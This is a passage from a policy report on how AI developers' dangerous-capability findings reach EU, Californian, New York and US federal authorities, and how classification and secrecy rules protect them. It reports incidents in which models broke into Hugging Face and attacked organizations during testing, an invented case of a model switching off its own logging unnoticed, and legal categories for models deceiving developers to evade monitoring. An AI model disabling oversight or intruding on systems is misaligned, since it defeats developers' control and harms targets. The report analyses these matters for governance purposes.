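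Article 78 alone does not settle these requests. In merger cases, the EU's Court of Justice has held that neither the public-access law nor a specific confidentiality rule automatically prevails, so officials must apply both. It has also let the Commission presume that most documents in some investigation files are confidential, without examining each one. The same presumption would make sense for Model Reports, but companies can't be sure it applies until a court confirms it. The department that houses the AI Office already receives routine requests. In *AI Act presentation* (2025), a request made through AskTheEU, it took an extra 15 working days to consult other services.

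EU classification offers much stronger protection, but a company can't classify its own report. An official would have to decide that disclosure could damage the interests of the EU or a member state. The Commission's security rules have four levels, from RESTREINT UE to TRES SECRET UE. From the second level up, readers need a clearance, and classified files must stay on systems approved for them. Classifying a whole Model Report would shut out any AI Office staff and outside experts who lack clearances, so classifying only a short annex would probably be more useful.

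Most filings are likely to fall below that line, in the category that EU bodies call sensitive non-classified information. The European Labour Authority (ELA, 2024) tells its staff to handle such documents only on secured work devices, and to protect them from onlookers and eavesdroppers when working elsewhere. The Commission has its own, similar rules. These rules would help prevent everyday carelessness, such as an official reading a report in view of others on a train, but would protect much less against a foreign intelligence service.

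### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

When the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, its model evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit. A small staff means fewer people who could leak findings, but it probably also means that more work goes to outside experts, whose security is harder to supervise.

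The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered how developers keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor use after release. The answers would help someone steal a model, so the office was collecting sensitive files within weeks of gaining its powers.

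Incidents soon took up much of the Commission's attention. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had said that Claude attacked three organizations during testing. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that on September 11 a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. In October the Commission asked both companies for details. By late November it had followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

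Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, which could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. On December 6 the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. If it opens proceedings, those replies could become part of a case file that outside lawyers and experts can read.

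It is uncertain how far the law covers testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act applies at all to models that escape a test environment. The Act exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Stanciuc's report nevertheless includes the view that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

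Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Article 78 protects whatever officials learn in the course of their work, including by phone. But informal contact gives officials no standard document to mark, store and eventually delete, and can make it unclear who was told what.

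### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

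Both duties are narrower than they sound. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of it. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to draw it out.

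The invented autonomy finding, in which the model switched off logging unnoticed, might therefore qualify. The developer may have to file a report within 15 days if the testers only wanted to see how well the model did research, but probably not if they built the test to see whether the model would sabotage its monitoring. The biology and cyber findings would not be incidents, because nobody has been hurt. They would appear in a quarterly summary only if the developer had assessed them as a risk from internal use. A state official could receive every report that SB 53 requires and still not know that an unreleased model can help amateurs with laboratory work.

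The law gives the summaries the strongest protection. The office must take "all necessary precautions" to limit reports related to internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and to protect them from unauthorized access. This imposes a duty of security as well as secrecy, although it names no technical standard. Ordinary incident reports have no equivalent protection. The autonomy incident might still qualify because it happened during internal use, and the developer should state this prominently when it files.

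The Office of Emergency Services and the state attorney general may pass incident reports on to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They do not have to get the developer's consent, remove hazardous passages or check how the recipient will store the report. The clause that allows this sharing does not mention the internal-use summaries, so the office has less authority to share them.

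Letting an emergency office forward reports makes sense because it is unlikely to employ many people who can assess a cyberattack by an AI model. But an official can strongly consider the risks and still email the whole file. It would be better to send the new recipient a summary first, and the rest only if they ask for it and can say how they will protect it.

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't use that law to force their release. But an exemption normally allows an agency to withhold a record and does not, by itself, forbid an official to release it. The exemption also may not protect every copy. The Legislature has its own open-records law, which SB 53's exemption doesn't mention, and a copy sent to the federal government falls under federal freedom-of-information law.

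### New York's RAISE Act and federal law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency division. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that rewrote it largely to follow California's model. Reports will now go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

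The clearest remaining difference is speed.

| Law | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
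| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |

A developer with a 72-hour deadline may not yet know which details are hazardous, so it would do better to send a short first report and add to it later than to attach raw logs to look cooperative.

New York's confidentiality provisions broadly follow California's, so they probably share its main weakness, which is that the rule about public requests is firmer than the rule about storage. The choice of the Department of Financial Services could help, because it already enforces detailed cybersecurity rules on the companies it regulates, covering matters such as access controls, encryption and testing for weaknesses. Those rules do not bind the department itself, but its staff know what a proper security standard looks like. They could publish one for the new office before the first reports arrive in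 January.

Federal law does not appear to have displaced either state's act. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposals for a national framework that would override them. Displacing a state statute takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court decision, so the executive order could not do it alone. In September 2026 the White House was still relying on the voluntary plan that Duball described, which does not replace any state filing.

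California's Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer could then follow those standards instead. That would improve security by reducing the number of copies of a report, but the state might no longer receive incident reports directly.

### How much security the laws require

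The EU's code gives companies far clearer security instructions than any of these laws gives the offices that receive their reports. Each signatory must say which attackers its defenses are meant to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The signatory must then explain in its Model Report how its defenses meet that goal.

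Nobody is required to write the same thing about the AI Office, the Office of Emergency Services or New York's new office. A report on a model's weaknesses may be easier to steal than the model, because it is a much smaller file and more organizations hold it. The simplest improvement would be for each office to adopt at least the goal that the code sets for companies. Even that wouldn't be enough for the worst findings, since a hostile state can easily spend more than €1 million.

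The EU can fine companies, and both states can seek civil penalties from developers that fail to report. These laws provide no comparable penalty for an office that loses a report. Companies may be able to sue the EU for damages after a leak, but damages wouldn't make a leaked laboratory method secret again.

### Channels for employees

In the EU, employees who know about a finding that their company has played down or not reported can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, people with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. The general complaint form and the channel for businesses that build on another company's model both require users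 to identify themselves. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* notes that those businesses can raise failures in incident reporting and cybersecurity, so they too may submit sensitive material.

EU whistleblower law adds protection against retaliation. The code itself only lists not retaliating, and giving an annual reminder of the company's whistleblower policy, as examples of a healthy risk culture.

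SB 53 protects a smaller group, employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and normally share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

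An engineer outside the safety team who comes across the same evidence has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A safety employee who writes to the Office of Emergency Services may have to do the same, because SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include the office, even though the office accepts incident reports from the public. New York's act creates no special channel, so employees there depend on the state's general labor law.

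Employees' reports through any of these channels can contain more hazardous material than a company's own filing, because a worried employee has little time to sort documents and a strong reason to prove the claim. SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests but does not apply the need-to-know rule that covers internal-use summaries to them. An employee can lower the risk by describing a dangerous document and telling officials where to find it, instead of attaching it. The attorney general and the AI Office should say on their reporting pages that a description and location are enough to start an inquiry.

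## Giving results to US federal agencies, and classification

No general federal law requires frontier developers to report dangerous-capability findings. A developer that wants to warn the federal government has several voluntary routes, some of which lead into the classified system. If officials classify a result, many of the developer's own safety staff may be unable to read it.

### Executive Order 14409

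President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model qualifies and, if it does, give the government early access to it.

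The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead this work. They must consult the White House cyber and science offices and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. The NSA director makes the final determination after consulting CISA, the two White House offices and others in the Department of War. The order does not require the director to consult NIST at that point, so CAISI can help design the test but has no guaranteed say in the decision.

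A participating developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive the model early so they can strengthen their defenses. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The inclusion of insider risk is encouraging, but the order doesn't define "appropriate". Its closing provisions also state that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that wants a remedy after a leak needs a signed agreement.

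The framework may contain details, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was finished in August and still unpublished in September.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, not biology or autonomy. Of the three invented findings, only the flaw in the water-treatment controller falls within its scope. Even for that flaw, the order provides for access to a model but creates no procedure for reporting what the developer has already found. It also doesn't specify how long agencies may keep their results.

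The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Developers that take part may face more probing questions about their training data and red-teaming results. Storing several companies' answers in federal systems would make those systems a more attractive target.

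### How voluntary the process is

The order rules out any mandatory license for releasing a model. But ten days after Trump signed it, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable 5. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model broadly only after the administration approved this in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute, because every developer has seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government.

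VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. That account supports the think tank's argument, although VandeHei approves of the arrangement.

This pressure affects security as well as competition. A developer that needs an agency's goodwill to launch a product is in a weak position to ask how the agency stores test results or to refuse a request for full transcripts. It may also be less eager to look for dangerous capabilities that could delay the launch.

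### What CAISI's agreements provide

CAISI has its own agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. CAISI later renegotiated those and, in May 2026, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, much as Bowen and colleagues recommend. The agreements cover national security risks in general, so CAISI can examine biological capabilities that fall outside the executive order.

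Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. This gives CAISI expertise it lacks, but it also means that people in several agencies may see a finding as soon as it is made. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

NIST has kept the terms of such agreements private. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that a spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities" when asked about the first two. Outsiders therefore can't check how long CAISI may keep results or who owns them. Ownership is especially important because it can determine whether the government may classify a result.

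Companies also report findings informally. VandeHei says that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about their unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. This is some evidence that companies and agencies can keep a finding quiet even when the law doesn't require companies to report it, though these companies had strong reasons of their own to cooperate.

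### The earlier duty to report

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing the largest models. The act lets the president gather information from industry for national defense. The initial threshold for reporting was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

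These companies had to report the results of their red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to acquire, find and exploit software flaws, or replicate itself. They also had to describe how they protected their model weights. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed collecting reports every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

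The Defense Production Act barred officials from disclosing information that a company had asked to keep confidential, unless the president determined that withholding it was contrary to the interest of national defense. An official who willfully broke this rule could face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Because the penalty covered only deliberate disclosure, the rule did little to make agencies secure their computers.

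| | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Yes, above a computing threshold | No general duty | No |
| Dangers covered | Biology, cyber, self-replication and others | National security risks in general | Cyber |
| What the government receives | The developer's test results and security measures | Access to models, plus shared information | Access to models for up to 30 days |
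| Confidentiality | A statute with criminal penalties | Unpublished terms | "Appropriate" requirements, without published details |

In June, Trump also replaced Biden's directive on AI and national security with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Biden's directive had put the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, in charge of classified tests for nuclear risks, and had asked for a plan for classified chemical and biological tests. The new memorandum orders standard methods for testing AI for national security, "at appropriate classification levels", but its public text does not mention biological or chemical tests. It also calls for a classified annex, so the government may have assigned those tests in secret.

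### What officials may classify

Presidents set most of the rules on classification by executive order. The main one, Executive Order 13526, dates from December 2009. Before classifying new information, an official must satisfy four conditions:

- The official holds "original classification authority". The president, the vice president, designated agency heads and officials to whom they delegate the power have it. They numbered about 1,900 in 2017.
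- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it, or someone else produced it for the government.
- The information falls into one of eight subject categories. These include cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, weaknesses in infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction.
- The official expects that unauthorized disclosure could damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

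Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, Secret if it could be expected to cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage. The order gives no scale for measuring these degrees of harm, so two officials could reasonably disagree about whether a finding that a model helps amateurs with laboratory work should be Secret or Top Secret. Officials must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about which one applies, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether to classify it at all.

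Under the executive order on classification, officials may not classify information to hide a violation of the law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. This second limit would probably protect a general study of how models learn to solve biology problems. It would give less protection to research on a mathematical flaw in a widely used cipher, because the order treats cryptology as a national security subject.

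Many more people classify information "derivatively". Anyone who copies, summarizes or builds on classified material must carry its markings into the new document. A developer's employee who attends a classified briefing and then writes a memo about it for colleagues could create a classified document without any official deciding to classify it.

### How information becomes public again

When officials classify information, they must set a date or event for declassifying it. The default is ten years if they can't choose an earlier date or event, and they can extend it to 25. An event suits many cyber findings. The flaw in the water controller, for example, could stay classified until plants have installed the fix. Records of permanent historical value normally lose their classification after 25 years, but agencies can seek exemptions for information that would help someone develop weapons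 of mass destruction. Some biological findings would probably qualify.

Officials must also declassify information earlier if it no longer meets the standard. Any member of the public can request a review of a specific document, and people with authorized access can challenge a classification decision internally. Internal challenges are of little use to a developer whose staff have no access. A leak does not automatically declassify anything, so cleared employees may have to keep treating a finding as classified after newspapers have printed it.

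### Clearances for people and sites

Anyone who reads classified information must have a clearance and a need to know, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The background investigation for a clearance covers matters such as finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and often takes months. Normally, only US citizens can get clearances. Agencies can grant limited access to a noncitizen with rare expertise, but not at the Top Secret level.

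The company needs a clearance too. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that it needs access. Investigators check the company for foreign ownership and influence, and its key managers must get clearances or formally give up access. To keep classified files, the company also needs approved storage and computers. The most sensitive intelligence stays in specially built rooms, and visitors must leave their phones outside.

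Some frontier developers already do classified work. In June, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* relayed a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, adapting Mythos for the agency's operations. But the people who install a model for an intelligence agency may not be the people who design its safeguards. Because of the need-to-know rule, a company can have cleared employees but none who are allowed to read a given finding.

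### Whether the government can classify a developer's own result

The second condition usually protects a finding that a developer makes with its own staff, money and test questions, because the government neither produced the finding nor owns it. Sending a copy to an agency probably does not put the finding under government control either, because the order defines control as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information.

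The government's rules for cleared contractors are more explicit. Information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. These rules do not cover companies without clearances, but a company with no access to classified information has an even stronger argument against classification of its findings.

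Government involvement in a test can quickly change the answer.

| Situation | Can officials classify the information? |
|---|---|
| The developer runs its own test with its own questions | Generally no |
| An agency analyzes the developer's report | Yes, but this restricts the analysis and not the developer's original |
| NSA staff test the model | Yes, because the government produced the result |
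| An agency pays the developer to run a test | Yes, because the developer produced the result for the government |
| The developer uses classified questions from an agency | Yes, where the result would reveal the classified material |
| The developer sells or assigns the finding to the government | Yes |

In each case where officials may classify, the finding must also meet the other conditions.

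The same capability can therefore be described in both a classified document and an unclassified one. Suppose the NSA finds that a model can break into a well-defended network, and the developer later gets the same result in its own simulation. The developer should be free to warn its customers about its own result. Warning them becomes harder if the employee who designed the simulation had already read the NSA's report, because officials might argue that the test drew on classified knowledge.

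Developers can avoid much of this trouble by finishing and dating their own evaluations before the government begins testing. They then have a version of the results that clearly doesn't draw on classified work. The agreement with the agency should also state who owns the results of joint tests and require the agency to identify any classified questions before the developer's staff see them.

A developer might sometimes want officials to classify its result, because classified information is kept on approved computers, only vetted people can read it, and leakers can be prosecuted. But the developer would then need permission to share the information with a manufacturer, a foreign government or its own engineers. It would probably do better to keep the original result under its own control and let the agency classify the parts that reveal government knowledge.

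The NSA is considering rules that would reach further into private research, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The options include requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limiting commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Executive Order 13526 would not by itself let the agency impose clearances on research that a company does with its own money and information, so the NSA would need the company's agreement or some other legal power.

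### Restricted Data and the Progressive case

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the ownership rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

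The definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who created the information. Lawyers often call it "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it. If a model worked out a restricted feature of a bomb during testing, the developer might have Restricted Data in an ordinary log file. Its testers would also have trouble recognizing the problem, because they would need classified knowledge to tell a real secret from a plausible mistake.

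The government tested this power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had used public documents, interviews and visits to nuclear facilities to work out an account of how a hydrogen bomb functions. When the magazine sent part of the draft to the Energy Department to check its accuracy, the government asked a federal court to stop publication.

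Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. US courts are very reluctant to block publication in advance, but Warren thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would restrict speech about technical details the public did not need to debate nuclear policy. He accepted that much of the information was publicly available but still thought Morland's synthesis could help another country build a bomb sooner.

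The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court decided whether the government can restrict information that private citizens work out for themselves.

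In Morland's case, the government filed some of its evidence in secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances to read it, but Morland and his editors declined clearances because the secrecy obligations that came with them could have prevented them from publishing. As a result, the lawyers could not fully discuss the case with their clients. A developer's safety staff might face the same problem today.

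The case gives the government a weak precedent for stopping a developer from publishing a nuclear finding. Morland was a determined amateur who combined public sources, and AI models can do that kind of work quickly, so an injunction against one company would not stop another company's model from reaching the same answer.

Biology and cybersecurity have no equivalent of Restricted Data. Congress could create one, but it would do much more harm than it does in nuclear weapons design. Few people outside government need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, whereas doctors, vaccine makers and university laboratories use much of the knowledge that could also help someone make a pathogen. A law that classified such knowledge as soon as it was created could make ordinary medical research a crime.

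### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work. When someone applies for a US patent, the patent office can show the application to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who violates the order can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for losses the order causes. Thousands of these orders are in force, although many cover inventions the government paid for.

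The NSA has used patent secrecy orders against civilian cryptography. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on his patent application for an encryption device. University leaders protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within a few months.

The act would rarely help to contain a dangerous-capability finding. A test score is not an invention, and patent law does not protect a purely mathematical discovery. A developer might seek a patent on a new tool for eliciting capabilities, and the government could then keep the application secret. But developers can usually protect such tools as trade secrets without applying for a patent. The act is more likely to hurt a developer that applies without considering the risk of a secrecy order, which could stop its staff from discussing a tool they use every day.

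### Nuclear secrets and Anthropic

Anthropic's work with the NNSA shows how an agency can use classified knowledge to help a company whose staff mostly lack clearances. In a partnership that began in 2024, Anthropic put a version of its Claude model in a Top Secret environment, where NNSA experts could ask it questions and judge the answers against their knowledge of weapons. Anthropic's researchers could not have done this properly, because writing a good question or recognizing a dangerous answer could require access to Restricted Data.

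The NNSA then produced a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's technical and policy staff. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. To do this, Anthropic did not have to give the NNSA its users' conversations or receive the secrets behind the indicators.

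The two organizations tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts. According to Anthropic's August 2025 account, it flagged 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts and none of the harmless ones. Real users' prompts are less predictable than artificial ones, and a patient attacker might find dangerous prompts that the classifier misses. Anthropic has since used the classifier on some Claude traffic.

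The arrangement worked because Anthropic needed only a rule for recognizing danger, not the reasons behind it. Biology experts could probably write similar indicators, although the boundary between weapons work and medicine is harder to draw. The arrangement would be less useful for the autonomy finding, because an engineer who wants to know why a model switched off its logging has to read what the model did.

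### When safety staff cannot read about their own model

A government test of Mythos shows what can happen without such a translation. Senator Mark Warner referred to the test at a congressional hearing in June 2026. Citing NSA director Joshua Rudd, he said Mythos could "break into almost all of our classified systems" within hours (*Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in Classified US Systems*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). A US official later clarified that Mythos had quickly identified weaknesses but had not necessarily exploited them. Anthropic has not disclosed what the test found (The Next Web, 2026).

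This difference affects which safeguards a model needs. A developer might let many defenders use a model that only finds weaknesses, because it can be very useful to them. If the model also exploits those weaknesses without help, the developer may need to block more requests and vet more customers. An uncleared safety researcher who had only the senator's remark and the official's correction would not know which policy to choose.

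The researcher might then repeat the test on simulated networks, even though the government already has the finding. Repeating it takes time and may miss what made the government's systems vulnerable. The company could instead block a broad range of cybersecurity requests, but that would also block legitimate defenders.

Much of the secret information in such a test is about the government's systems. The researcher needs to know what tools the model had, how much human help it received, which steps it completed and where it got stuck, but not which network failed or where that network is. An agency that plans to share what the researcher needs should record the two kinds of information separately from the start. Executive Order 13526 already requires officials to mark which portions of a document are classified, which makes it easier to release the rest.

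Executive Order 14409 allows agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate" but sets no deadline. The NSA could promise each participating developer an unclassified summary with enough detail to choose safeguards, delivered within a few days of the test. If that is impossible, the agency should explain the result to at least one cleared person who has authority over the release.

Developers should also get security clearances for a few safety researchers before those researchers need access to classified information. NSPM-11 directs agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, and these partnerships may include joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff. Vetting could be a first step toward a clearance, though it is not the same as one. Even with a clearance, a researcher who told colleagues to block a certain kind of request might be unable to explain why, and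 the colleagues could not check whether the advice was sound. This might be tolerable for a single filter, but it would be a poor way to retrain a model.

In an emergency, agency heads can disclose classified information to people without clearances if necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. This exception could help if a model were about to cause serious harm, but it is less likely to cover a developer that wants to improve its safeguards before a launch next month.

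### Criticism of the NSA's two roles

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. With no outside check, a mistake in the test could go unnoticed. A test that is too easy might classify ordinary models as dangerous, and one that uses poor elicitation might miss a dangerous model.

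The order's wording leaves some doubt about how far the director's power extends. It requires agencies to determine the threshold for designating a model, then gives "such a determination" to the director, which could mean only the threshold. IAPS, a think tank, reads the order as also giving the director the decision on individual models, and the Federation reads it similarly. The order doesn't give that decision to anyone else.

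The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofits that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. These centers already have secure facilities and experience with AI or cybersecurity, and because their outside work is limited, they do not depend on AI companies for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that receive models early.

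An outside assessor would probably catch some technical errors, but it would also add time to a review that can last only 30 days and give another organization access to sensitive results. The Federation considers these drawbacks manageable because the centers already work for the department. But that relationship also makes them less independent of the government. One of the Federation's suggested centers, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, has long done cryptology research for the NSA. It may understand the test well, but it would be checking the work of an important client. An assessor with a different sponsor would be more convincing.

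Other critics object to the secrecy itself. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the process with reviews of drugs and vehicles, where some combination of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records lets outsiders find mistakes. The comparison has limits, since publishing how a drug is tested does not help anyone make a weapon. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also from Tech Policy Press, is more modest. It accepts that some technical details should stay classified but calls on the government to state openly which kinds of capability trigger a designation, what standard of evidence applies and how the NSA director decides.

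The best argument for the present arrangement is the NSA's expertise. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff both to red-team the top models and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Its analysts know which attacks work against real systems, and a test based on that knowledge has to be classified. Having one agency design the test and make the decision also limits the number of readers and avoids delays between offices. The months of secrecy before the December announcement suggest that the approach can work.

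VandeHei's claim may be too strong as a general defense. CAISI's evaluations show that useful testing also happens outside the NSA, and the NNSA knows far more than the NSA about nuclear weapons. The NSA's expertise is a good reason to put it in charge of judging a model's ability to break codes, but a weaker reason to leave its judgment unchecked.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might prefer to exploit a weakness quietly. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened suspicions that the agency had deliberately weakened a standard for generating random numbers, and NIST later withdrew the method. There is no sign that the NSA chose to exploit a weakness quietly this time, since in December 2026 it publicly urged operators to replace vulnerable encryption. Still, a developer that reports a cryptographic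 flaw should also tell CISA or CAISI, which have no code-breaking mission.

The government could answer part of the criticism by publishing the categories of capability and the steps in the decision, while keeping the test questions, targets and scores classified. OpenAI already publishes a description of the cyber abilities in its top risk tier, so a comparable government description would give attackers little new information. An assessor from outside the NSA could then repeat a small sample of the classified tests, which would expose the results to only a few more people.

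## Borrowing the rules for disclosing software vulnerabilities

Classification can keep a finding secret for decades. People who look for software flaws usually plan to keep them secret for only a few months, because they expect someone to fix the flaw before they publish. Researchers and manufacturers have developed customs for handling reports during those months, and governments have since added laws. The customs work well when a model finds a flaw in another company's product, but they are harder to apply when the finding is about what the model itself can do.

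### From private report to publication

In the invented example of the water-treatment controller, coordinated vulnerability disclosure begins when the AI developer, as the finder, privately sends the manufacturer enough detail to reproduce the flaw. If the manufacturer doesn't respond, the developer can turn to an intermediary. Disclosure guidance from the NSA describes how third-party coordinators and national incident response teams can supplement a manufacturer's own program or substitute for it. US export rules exempt some exchanges of this kind.

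The manufacturer then confirms the flaw and works out which versions have it, and the two sides agree on an embargo. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, helped make 90 days the usual length. If the manufacturer releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix. If there is no fix by day 90, the team normally publishes anyway. It allows only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, an older coordinator, allows 45 days by default.

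The embargo works because of the threat of publication. A manufacturer that could keep a flaw secret forever would have little reason to pay for a fix, and many manufacturers ignored private reports before researchers began setting deadlines.

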